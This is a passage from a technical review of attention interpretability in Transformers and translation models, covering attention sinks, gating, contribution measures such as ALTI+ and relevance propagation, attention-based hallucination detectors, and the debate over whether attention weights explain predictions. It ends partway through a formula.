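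| Gate | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| On the attention output | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| On the attention output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.90 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 5.82 |

With the third gate, which can't shut a head off, the sink remained almost as strong as before. The fourth gate acts on the value vectors before they are mixed, so it can't depend on which token is attending, and it removed only part of the sink. Both results support the idea that a sink lets a head add nothing at particular steps.

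Gating makes the attention map look cleaner, but the weights can still be misleading. The best gate's value averaged only 0.116. An ordinary word could have a weight of 0.9 in a head whose gate is close to zero and still contribute very little. Measuring its contribution requires the gate and the value vector as well as the attention weight.

Another design adds a learned constant to the softmax:

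αₜⱼ = exp(eₜⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(eₜₖ))

Each head learns its own b, which acts like the score of an extra position with a value vector of zero. The weights on the real tokens can then sum to less than 1, so the attention map shows how far a head has abstained. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use this design. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, tested it in small language models. It lowered the loss by 0.0185 nats at 10 million parameters and by 0.0103 nats at 350 million, though the second result is less certain because its standard error was 0.0084.

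Wang argues that gates on value vectors partly let a head abstain and also filter irrelevant content out of individual vectors. In Wang's experiments, abstention accounted for almost all of the benefit in the smallest models, but filtering mattered as much by 350 million parameters. This may explain why earlier studies gave different reasons for why gating works. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) lists several rival remedies, including a rectified softmax and a learned filter on the softmax weights.

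Researchers disagree about whether models need sinks. Barbero and colleagues consider them necessary for learning from long contexts, and *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves a version of this for tasks that depend on a trigger. But *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that sinks can be suppressed without making a language model worse. It also finds that sinks bias some heads towards nearby tokens, which suggests that they do more than let a head do nothing. Qiu and colleagues' gated models did better with hardly any sink, including on long texts. The proof and the gating results are compatible if a model needs some way to abstain, since ordinary softmax attention offers few besides sinks.

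### Different weights, same output

Different attention weights can produce the same head output, even when the value vectors are the same. Suppose three positions have one-dimensional value vectors of 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. The first set gives the middle word the most weight and the second gives it the least, but the rest of the network receives the same number.

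Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that different attention weights can produce the same output whenever the input is long enough. If a head's value vectors have d components and the input has n positions, there are at least n − d − 1 independent ways to change the weights without changing their sum or the output. In the example, n is 3 and d is 1, so the only way is to add the same amount to both outer weights and subtract twice that amount from the middle one. The weights must stay positive, but softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a small change is always possible.

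The heads in BERT and the basic Transformer have 64 components. The sentences and story prompts discussed so far average fewer than 30 words, so this problem should seldom affect them, but it does affect news articles and long contexts.

Brunner and colleagues proposed a measure called effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In BERT, effective attention became less correlated with the ordinary weights as inputs grew beyond 64 tokens. The ordinary weights' peak on the separator in the middle layers also disappeared under this measure, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues later found using norms.

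### What a column contains

Norms and effective attention both measure how much a position contributes. Because of context mixing, a position's vector contains information from other words as well as the word that labels its column.

To measure the mixing in BERT, Brunner and colleagues computed how sensitive each vector is to each input token:

cᵢⱼ = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

Here xᵢ is the input embedding of token i, and eⱼ is the vector at position j after some layer. The shares for one vector add up to 1. The study used 408 examples, averaging 58 tokens each.

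| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

After the last layer, about nine tenths of a typical vector's sensitivity is to tokens other than its own, mostly nearby ones. Its own token accounts for the remaining tenth, which is still about six times the share it would have if all 58 tokens counted equally. A heavily attended word can therefore contribute little itself even when its column contributes a lot, and a word that gets hardly any attention can influence the output through its neighbours' columns.

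A word remains identifiable after mixing. Brunner and colleagues used a simple linear transformation to match 93 percent of the vectors in the last layer to the correct input token. A small share of the sensitivity is evidently enough to identify the word at a position.

These figures come from BERT, which has twice as many layers as the translation encoders described here and a different training task, so mixing may be weaker or stronger in translation encoders. The alignment results suggest that translation encoders also preserve word identity, because the decoder could hardly put its largest weight on the right source word so often if the vectors at different positions had become interchangeable.

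## Does diffuse attention mean that the model ignores its input?

Diffuse attention doesn't by itself mean that a model ignores its input. Attention weights sum to 1 over the source at every step, so they can't show how much the next word depends on the source as a whole versus the target prefix. Researchers have developed other methods to estimate this. Some translations are hallucinated, meaning they are fluent but unrelated to the source. In German-English translation, the worst hallucinations came with attention stuck on a few tokens rather than spread evenly. But a detector based on such abnormal attention did little better than chance across 18 translation directions.

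### Dividing a prediction between source and prefix

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, adapted a method from image recognition called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the score of the most probable next token and passes that score back through the network, layer by layer, until all of it has reached the input tokens. At each neuron j, the basic rule (leaving out bias terms) is

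Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ × zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, and zᵢⱼ is the amount that neuron i in the layer below adds to it. The plus sign means that negative amounts count as zero. If three neurons add 3, 1 and −2 to a neuron with a relevance of 0.4, they receive relevances of 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Softmax and normalization need an approximation, but the total relevance stays the same.

In a translation model, some of the relevance passes to the encoder at each decoder layer and from there to the source tokens. The rest reaches the tokens of the prefix. With the total scaled to 1,

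Rₜ(source) + Rₜ(prefix) = 1

Voita and colleagues trained English-French Transformers on 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs. They averaged the shares over 1,000 test pairs that all had the same source length and the same target length, for example 20 and 23 tokens, and reported the results as curves.

The source share is 1 for the first token, which has no prefix, then falls as the translation grows and drops sharply at the end-of-sentence token. At that token and the final punctuation mark, the source contributions are very spread out, perhaps because the decision to stop depends on the whole sentence. Spread-out contributions can therefore be part of normal translation. Models trained on more data had higher source shares and more concentrated source contributions.

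Voita and colleagues then gave the decoder prefixes from unrelated sentences. The source share fell at every position, even when the prefix was one token long, and the source contributions became spread out, with roughly constant entropy. The fall was smallest in a model trained with minimum risk training, which scores whole candidate translations instead of predicting each word after a correct prefix. This supports the idea that ordinary training makes a model rely too much on its prefix by always supplying a correct one.

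The source can still determine the translation when its share is low late in a sentence, because the prefix also came from the source. If the model has just written "Mr" because the source contains a name, the method counts whatever "Mr" contributes to the next word as the prefix's contribution.

### ALTI+

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, developed a second measure, ALTI+. It uses the fact that the output of an attention block is a sum of vectors. In encoder-decoder attention, each source position supplies one vector, and the residual connection supplies another. ALTI+ compares each of these with the output y:

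cⱼ = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − Tⱼ‖) / Σₖ max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − Tₖ‖)

Tⱼ is the vector from source j after normalization, and ‖ ‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's components. A vector gets a share of 0 if it has zero length or points away from the output. The measure therefore accounts for direction, unlike a norm alone.

The residual connection carries information from the prefix, so ALTI+ divides the connection's share among the prefix tokens by applying the same formula to the decoder's self-attention. Another set of shares describes how the encoder has mixed the source words. ALTI+ then multiplies the shares along each path through the network and adds up the products.

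For an invented decoder with one layer, suppose that the first encoder vector contributes 0.5, the second 0.1 and the residual connection 0.4. Suppose also that the first source word accounts for 0.6 of the first encoder vector and 0.3 of the second. Its total share is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.33

The second source word gets the remaining 0.27 of the source's share, and the prefix gets 0.4.

In the fifth layer of a German-English model, the cross-attention contributions had an alignment error rate of 38.8 percent, lower than the raw weights or the norms. In almost every layer, the more attention the source's end token received, the more the residual connection contributed, which fits the view that this token lets the decoder skip the source. The encoder mixed words less than Brunner and colleagues' figures for BERT would suggest, though the two studies measured mixing differently. A source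 word accounted for 41 percent of the final vector at its own position in this model and for over 47 percent in a larger multilingual one.

Ferrando and colleagues also induced hallucinations by adding an unknown-word token to the prefix. They counted a translation as a hallucination if its BLEU score was no more than 3 and the original translation's was at least 20. The source share fell steeply in these cases, but this is weak evidence about ordinary hallucinations because the experiment disturbed the prefix, the same part of the input that then gained influence. The multilingual model also had a much lower source share when translating from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish.

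The two methods can give different results. In Voita and colleagues' model, the source's end token contributed more to the translation than any other source position, while Ferrando and colleagues found almost no contribution from it in cross-attention. The two studies used different models and language pairs, but they also defined contribution differently. ALTI+ also stops before the final step that turns the decoder's vector into word probabilities, so it can't explain why the model gave one word a higher probability than another.

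### Attention during hallucinations

Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues found in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) that many common translation architectures could produce text completely unrelated to the source, and that the attention matrix showed signs of this. According to Voita and colleagues, almost all the weight in these early attention maps was on the end-of-sentence token and punctuation.

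Hallucinations are rare, which makes them hard to study. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) released 3,415 annotated German-English translations from an ordinary Transformer, chosen from 1.8 million with the help of ten methods for finding likely errors. About 300 of the 3,415 are hallucinations. In one, a German sentence about moving into the rooms, opening the windows and enjoying the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

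Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, used these data to test detectors based on attention. They averaged the attention weights over the heads of the last decoder layer and then over all the output steps, which leaves a single average row π. Their first detector, Wass-to-Unif, measures how far this row is from giving each of the n source tokens equal weight:

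s = ½ Σⱼ |πⱼ − 1/n|

This is the share of the weight that would have to move to make the row uniform. In the invented examples with four steps and four source words, the share is 0.60 for the fixed map and 0 for both the aligned and flat maps. The detector therefore flags fixed attention but can't distinguish flat attention from a perfect alignment.

The second detector, Wass-to-Data, compares the average row with the average rows of good translations of similar length. It measures the distance between two rows with optimal transport, which finds the smallest total of weight moved times distance moved needed to turn one distribution into the other. The score is the average distance to the four nearest good translations. Wass-Combo uses the first detector when that detector's score is extremely high and the second one otherwise.

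The table gives each detector's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen other translation. Guessing would give 50 percent. Fully detached translations have no support in the source, strongly detached ones have a little, and oscillatory ones wrongly repeat words or phrases.

| Detector | All hallucinations | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
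|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wass-to-Unif | 80.4 | 96.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 |
| Wass-to-Data | 84.2 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 87.8 |
| Wass-Combo | 87.2 | 96.6 | 78.9 | 85.7 |
| Source share (ALTI+) | 84.3 | 98.2 | 73.8 | 71.4 |
| Probability of the translation | 83.4 | 95.6 | 80.2 | 71.1 |

Four of the five methods detect fully detached translations easily, but Wass-to-Data detects them less reliably. Wass-Combo wrongly flagged 3.6 percent of other translations when its threshold was set to catch 90 percent of the fully detached ones, and 47.6 percent when it was set to catch 90 percent of all hallucinations. It also missed fully detached outputs that copied the German sentence exactly, because copying produces a mostly diagonal attention map.

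Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tested source share on the same translations. At a threshold that caught 90 percent of fully detached hallucinations, 67.4 percent of the flagged translations were fully detached, compared with 31.0 percent when translations were flagged by their probability. For all hallucinations, the figure for source share was only 12.5 percent, hardly better than the roughly 9 percent that would come from flagging every translation.

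Source share was more useful for replacing bad translations. Dale and colleagues generated several alternatives for each sentence and chose the one with the highest source share. This reduced the number of hallucinations human judges found by a factor of 2.5 to 3, about as much as choosing with a separate model trained to judge translation quality.

### Stuck attention and source share

Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, examined all six decoder layers of the German-English model. They measured how concentrated each attention row was and how far the weight moved between consecutive steps. (Their method section calls low concentration a warning sign, but their results point the other way.)

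| Average over steps and layers | Hallucinations | Correct translations |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of each row from uniform | 0.296 | 0.249 |
| Distance between consecutive rows | 0.082 | 0.124 |

Attention was more concentrated and more static in hallucinations. In fully detached ones, the same source position had the largest weight at nearly every step. A detector based on how often the most heavily weighted position changes reached an AUROC of 95.7 percent for fully detached translations, but only 50.8 percent for repetitive ones. Using concentration to detect fully detached translations gave an AUROC above 93 percent in the second to fifth layers and 75.0 percent in the last.

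A static map doesn't always come with a low source share. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) made an English-Chinese model hallucinate by misspelling source words, capitalizing them or inserting an extra token. When a few letters were missing from a passage about Republicans Abroad and the party convention, the model translated it as a Chinese sentence about administrators' right to delete comments. Using layer-wise relevance propagation, they found that the source share was slightly higher in such hallucinations than in the original translations, by about 0.1. This contradicts what Voita and colleagues found with random prefixes.

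However, the source contributions stayed much the same from step to step and were concentrated on a few tokens near the beginning of the source. Xu and colleagues trained a small classifier on these features and tested it on natural hallucinations. Its AUROC was 91.4 percent for German-English and 96.5 percent for English-Chinese. A classifier that used attention weights instead of relevance reached 70.1 and 68.6 percent. A large source share therefore shows that the source's vectors had a lot of influence in the network's calculation, but not that the translation reflects the source's meaning.

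### Beyond German-English translation

In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with a multilingual model on 18 translation directions, including some with little training data, such as English into Yoruba. The attention-based optimal-transport detector performed close to chance. The translation's probability was the most reliable internal signal of hallucinations, and a version of ALTI that measures how much the model used each source token was the best at finding omissions. Dale and colleagues blame the attention detector's failure on confusing attention with attribution, though they didn't isolate the cause.

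Onyshchuk and colleagues' detector also transferred poorly to summarization. With T5, a pretrained encoder-decoder model, it identified unfaithful summaries with a balanced accuracy of about 57 percent on both CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, where guessing gives 50. Even this is optimistic, because they chose the threshold on the test data. A supervised checker scored 69.9 and 74.3 percent. They suggest that an unfaithful summary can attend to the right passage and then misrepresent it, which is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

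Detectors for language models without an encoder also use attention, though a head in such a model can put all its weight outside the source. *AggTruth* (2025) adds up the attention that generated tokens give to a supplied passage. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026), attention to the source document and attention entropy accounted for over 88 percent of the classifier's feature importance across seven models. Faithful reading spread attention broadly over the source. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) likewise associates hallucination with a shift from distributed attention to attention sinks. Its classifier relied most on sinks with long value vectors, so these sinks probably did more than absorb spare weight.

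In these studies too, concentrated attention is more suspicious than diffuse attention. The story model of Fan and colleagues had concentrated, static attention, so a detector designed for translation might well flag its stories. But prompt ranking showed that the model used its prompts to some extent. Static attention may be normal for stories, even though it is unusual in translation.

### Four combinations

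An attention map may or may not align words, and the input's influence may be strong or weak. Maps that don't align words include flat maps and maps that keep focusing on the same few tokens. Three of the four combinations of alignment and influence have reasonably clear examples.

| Attention map | Influence of the input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Strong | Ordinary translation, and exact copies of the source |
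| Aligned | Weak | No well-documented case for a whole output |
| Not aligned | Strong | The larger translation model of Garg and colleagues |
| Not aligned (stuck on a few tokens) | Weak | Fully detached German-English hallucinations |

The second combination is possible. If the vectors that attention retrieves are very short, the residual connection can determine the next word even when the largest attention weight is on that word's counterpart in the source. But showing that this happens in a real model would require finding a good alignment and measuring how much the source influences the same outputs.

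In the third case, the penultimate layer of Garg and colleagues' model aligned words badly, but the model must have used the source, because it translated well. Its other layers may have aligned better. Ferrando and colleagues found a clearer case of steady influence, although they measured contributions instead of attention weights. In their multilingual model, the tags that mark the languages contributed almost equally at every step. A language tag doesn't correspond to any single output word, but it is relevant to almost all of them. Its contribution dropped only for words such as "Mr. Williams" and "hobby", which can stay the same across languages.

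Even in the fourth case, the input may have some influence. The sentence about friendly staff is a wrong translation, but it reads like part of a hotel review, and the German sentence is about hotel rooms, so the model may have kept only the topic.

### Swapping and deleting the prompt

An experimenter has to change an input to find out whether it matters. Suppose two story models have identical decoders, but model A's encoder produces the same vectors for every prompt, while model B's produces different vectors for different prompts. If B's vectors for one prompt happen to equal A's, both decoders compute exactly the same thing for that prompt, with the same attention map and total source share. No measurement of the decoder on that prompt alone can show that A ignores its prompts while B may depend on them heavily.

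Real translation models may have a milder problem. *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (2022) reports that hallucinations often occur together with a deficient encoder. In those cases, information may already be missing before attention is applied.

A prompt swap takes a story y, its own prompt x and another prompt x′, and compares the story's probability under both:

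D = Σₜ [log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) − log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x′)]

If the model ignores its prompts, D is zero for every story and every pair of prompts. Small differences per token add up over a long text. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 7 nats over 700 tokens, which makes the story about 1,100 times more probable under its own prompt than under the other. Prompt ranking makes this comparison with ten prompts at once.

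The differences in the sum may be close to zero late in the story even if the prompt determined how it began, because a prefix that already mentions a mage and a warrior can largely replace the prompt. Letting the model write a new story for each prompt includes the prompt's indirect influence through the prefix. With random sampling, though, two stories from the same prompt also differ, so the comparison needs several stories per prompt.

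Deleting part of a prompt can show whether that part matters. If removing "Warrior" makes later mentions of the Warrior less probable, the model was using that word. If nothing changes, another part of the prompt may have supplied the same information. Deleting the whole prompt is harder to interpret, because a model that was never trained on an empty prompt may behave strangely for that reason alone. Replacing the prompt with another real one avoids this problem.

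A large change in the output doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses its input well. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) defines one kind of hallucination as a drastic change in the translation when the source is slightly disturbed. The passage about Republicans Abroad is an example, since a few missing letters changed the whole translation. The experimenter therefore also has to check that the change suits the new input, as prompt ranking does.

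## Can attention weights count as an explanation of an output?

Attention weights alone are not a reliable explanation of an output. They show how a model mixed its encoder vectors, but a very different mix often leads to the same prediction. The first evidence for this came in 2019 from text classifiers, many of which barely need attention. Translation models rely on it more, and altering their weights usually changes the content words they produce, but often leaves function words such as "the" and "of" unchanged. Diffuse maps are especially weak evidence, because many other maps could have produced nearly the same output.

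### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. In their example, a judge sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may accept the prediction for reasons that played no part in it.

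Comparing an explanation with human judgement measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human labels to test faithfulness, because people don't know how the model works. Their advice applies to the alignment error rate, since a low rate means that a translation model's attention agrees with annotators but doesn't show why the model chose its words. By the same reasoning, an attention map that looks nothing like an alignment could still be faithful.

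As nobody can look up a model's true reasoning, tests of faithfulness are indirect. Jacovi and Goldberg found that they depend on three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently, so deleting the important parts should change the output.

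The third assumption is doubtful for a neural network because it can combine words in complicated ways. Jacovi and Goldberg don't necessarily endorse the assumption. Much of the dispute about attention is over which of these assumptions a fair test may use.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested this on text classification, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). In most of their models, a recurrent encoder read the text in both directions, attention combined the encoder's vectors once, and a final layer made the prediction.

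One of their importance measures was the gradient, which shows how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The other was leave-one-out, which deletes a word and records how much the prediction changes. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ:

τ = (share of word pairs in the same order) − (share in the opposite order)

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.37 means that two rankings put about 69% of word pairs in the same order. Unrelated rankings would agree on 50%.

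| Task | Attention and gradients, recurrent encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent encoder | Attention and gradients, no context mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN news | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Natural language inference | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

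The ranges cover the different classes a model could predict. The last column is for a simple encoder that processes each word separately. Its higher values suggest that much of the disagreement arises because the other encoders mix information between words. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise to τ. But noise should also have weakened the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, which on average was more than 0.2 higher than the correlation between attention and leave-one-out.

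They then changed the weights while keeping the encoder's vectors the same. In one negative film review, much of the original attention was on the word "waste". Moving most of the weight to "was" left the model's output at 0.01, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Randomly shuffling the weights changed that output by a median of only 0.006.

For every test text, Jain and Wallace also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, they found weights with a divergence close to 0.69. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes. A few words in these notes probably reveal the diagnosis,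 and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations, at least with recurrent encoders. They acknowledged that a prediction might have several valid explanations. They did not test translation or other tasks that generate text.

### Deleting what gets the most attention

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether the weights at least rank the vectors that enter the attention layer by importance. This is an easier test to pass, because it doesn't matter which words each vector contains information about. They set the weight of a chosen vector to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted the ratings of reviews.

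In models that attend to whole sentences, removing the most attended sentence changed the predicted class in 8 to 12% of texts, and removing a random sentence from those same texts did not. Only the random removal changed the class in 1 to 3% of texts, so the weights are somewhat related to importance. But in 84 to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the class. Serrano and Smith think redundancy explains part of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

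They then removed vectors one after another, starting with the most attended, until the predicted class changed. For comparison, they removed them in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order changed the class in fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. Many decisions therefore didn't depend on the few vectors with the largest weights.

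Context mixing again made a large difference. In models that attend to individual words, the predicted class changed after far fewer removals when the encoder mixed in only two neighbours on each side of a word. With no encoder, it changed after even fewer, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better.

Serrano and Smith warn that this test would not transfer easily to translation or language modelling. With tens of thousands of possible next words, almost any change might alter the most probable one.

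### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the experiments with altered weights. They argued that a trained part of the network computes the attention weights and the other parts learned to work with it, so the weights are not free parameters. Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, and the model predicts a single number from them, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights lead to the same number.

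Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. This is a good reply if an explanation only has to be plausible. It is less convincing if an explanation has to identify which words were responsible, because "waste" and "was" can't both have been the main reason for the same prediction.

They trained models whose attention weights were always equal to find out which tasks need attention at all. The scores are F1, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

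| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded the last two tasks because learned attention made almost no difference in them. They argue that attention can't serve as an explanation when a task doesn't require it.

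They also trained the same model from eight random starting points. For notes that didn't indicate diabetes, the weights varied widely between runs, so the extreme alternatives that Jain and Wallace found for these notes look less remarkable. But the variation can also count against attention as an explanation if models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way, because their explanations then shouldn't depend on the random starting point.

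A further test used the recurrent model's attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word on its own. With these weights, the simpler network reached an F1 of 0.905 on film reviews, compared with 0.888 when it learned its own weights and 0.863 with equal ones. The order was the same on the other three tasks. The weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task. But the recurrent model may not have relied on those words, because its encoder could have moved their information to other positions.

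Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to copy the original predictions with different attention weights. On film reviews, one such model had an F1 of 0.906, and its weights diverged from the originals by 0.405 on average. Such models therefore exist, but their attention could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's separate searches had suggested without changing the predictions more. The simpler network also did poorly with weights from such models on three of the four tasks, with an F1 of 0.700 on film reviews.

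"Attention is not Explanation" and "Attention is not not Explanation" disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter, who wrote the second paper, agree that their own results should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the only correct explanation of a prediction.

Neely and colleagues later questioned the correlation results too, as Chaszczewicz (2023) describes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* They argued in 2021 that agreement with another importance measure is a valid test only if that measure is nearly perfect, and they found little correlation among a range of such measures. Low agreement between attention and gradients therefore shows that the two methods differ, but not which of them is wrong.

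### Do the results carry over to translation?

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argued that the dispute had focused on tasks where attention has little effect. In a classifier that reads a single text, a word's attention score depends only on that word's encoder vector and fixed parameters. Attention then acts as a gate that scales each word's contribution. In translation, the score also depends on the decoder's state, so the same source word can get a different weight at each step.

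They compared recurrent models with learned, equal and shuffled weights. The scores below are accuracy in percent for the first two tasks and BLEU for translation.

| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights from training onwards | Equal weights imposed after training | Shuffled after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| Natural language inference | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 34.7 |
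| Translating image captions | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Translating news commentary | 12.6 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Attention clearly matters much more in translation than in sentiment classification, but the result for natural language inference is harder to interpret. In the formula Vashishth and colleagues give for this model, the second sentence affects the prediction only through the attention weights. With equal weights, the model has no access to that sentence, so its accuracy falls to chance, about one in three. This shows that the weights carry necessary information, but not that the most heavily weighted words are the reasons for the prediction.

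The third column of the table also shows how well a model translates with a fixed context vector, because equal weights give the same vector at every output step. The caption translator kept two thirds of its BLEU score under this restriction, while the news translator kept less than a third. Captions may be easier because they are short and simple.

Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to a prediction. They used film reviews and bAbI, a set of simple questions about short passages. With the original weights, people found the words relevant in 84% of reviews and 98.5% of bAbI questions. With the weights shuffled, the predictions were still correct for 84% of reviews but only 24% of questions. The human judgements measure plausibility, while shuffling the weights comes closer to testing faithfulness. For film reviews, the weights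 were plausible even though the predictions hardly depended on them.

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tested individual output words by altering a recurrent German-English model's attention weights at one step at a time, leaving the rest of the translation unchanged. In one sentence, the model produced "accessible" with most of its attention on the German counterpart "verfügbar". It still produced "accessible" when "verfügbar" got no weight and "alle" ("everyone") got the most.

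| Change to the weights | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 33% | 6% |
| All equal | 53% | 11% |
| Largest weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of these three | 68% | 21% |
| Only the largest weight kept | 71% | 83% |
| All set to zero | 9% | 0% |

Because 68% of the output tokens were function words, about 53% of all tokens could stay the same under at least one of the first three changes. A wider search might have found more such tokens. The end-of-sentence token stayed the same in 94% of cases, so attention is a poor guide to why a translation stopped early.

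The decoder could produce more than half of the function words when equal attention weights gave it an even mix of the source, but hardly any when zero weights left the context vector empty, and those were all commas. Function words therefore seem to need some information from the source without needing attention to select a particular word, whereas most content words did need that selection. The decoder had never received an empty vector in training, though, which may account for some of the drop.

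Jacovi and Goldberg had called for a graded measure of faithfulness, since a single counterexample is enough to show that almost any method is not perfectly faithful. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, proposed this one:

F = (output tokens that change under every test) / (all output tokens)

Moradi and colleagues again tested the model by shuffling the attention weights, making them equal and removing the largest one. For ordinary German-English translation, F was 76% for content words and 32% for function words. They then trained the model further so that altered weights would make its original word less probable. This raised F to 89% for content words and 86% for function words without making the translations worse.

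The higher score shows that the decoder had become more dependent on its attention weights, but it doesn't prove that the most attended source word was the reason for each output word. A decoder that changed its output after any disturbance would get a perfect score, whatever its original attention map looked like.

### Why diffuse maps are weak evidence

A short calculation shows when different attention maps lead to nearly the same output. Suppose that α and α′ are two possible rows for the same step. They mix the same encoder vectors, so their context vectors differ by

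c − c′ = Σⱼ (αⱼ − α′ⱼ) hⱼ

Let h̄ be the mean of the encoder vectors. Both rows sum to 1, so their differences sum to 0, and subtracting h̄ from every vector leaves the result unchanged:

c − c′ = Σⱼ (αⱼ − α′ⱼ)(hⱼ − h̄)

If every encoder vector is within a distance ε of the mean, it follows that

‖c − c′‖ ≤ ε Σⱼ |αⱼ − α′ⱼ|

The sum on the right is at most 2, reached when the two rows put their weight on entirely different words. Changing the attention therefore cannot move the context vector by more than 2ε. In a Transformer, the value vectors replace hⱼ.

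For example, suppose the mean of four encoder vectors has length 10 and each vector is within 0.5 of it. Replacing four equal weights of 0.25 with 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 changes the weights by 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.2 in total. The context vector moves by at most 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, or about 6% of its length. The first set of weights is diffuse and the second is concentrated on one word, but the decoder receives almost the same input. This bound applies to the context vector, not the final prediction, so the decoder's later layers could still amplify the small difference.

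Similar encoder vectors also make diffuse attention more likely, because favoring one position over another then barely changes the output, and training may leave the weights close to their initial values. A diffuse map can therefore be a sign that the weights hardly affect the output, but it isn't proof. The output may instead depend on an even mix of very different vectors, and changing the weights would then change it a great deal.

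Deletion tests have trouble telling these cases apart. Removing position j and rescaling the other weights moves the context vector by

αⱼ / (1 − αⱼ) × ‖hⱼ − c‖

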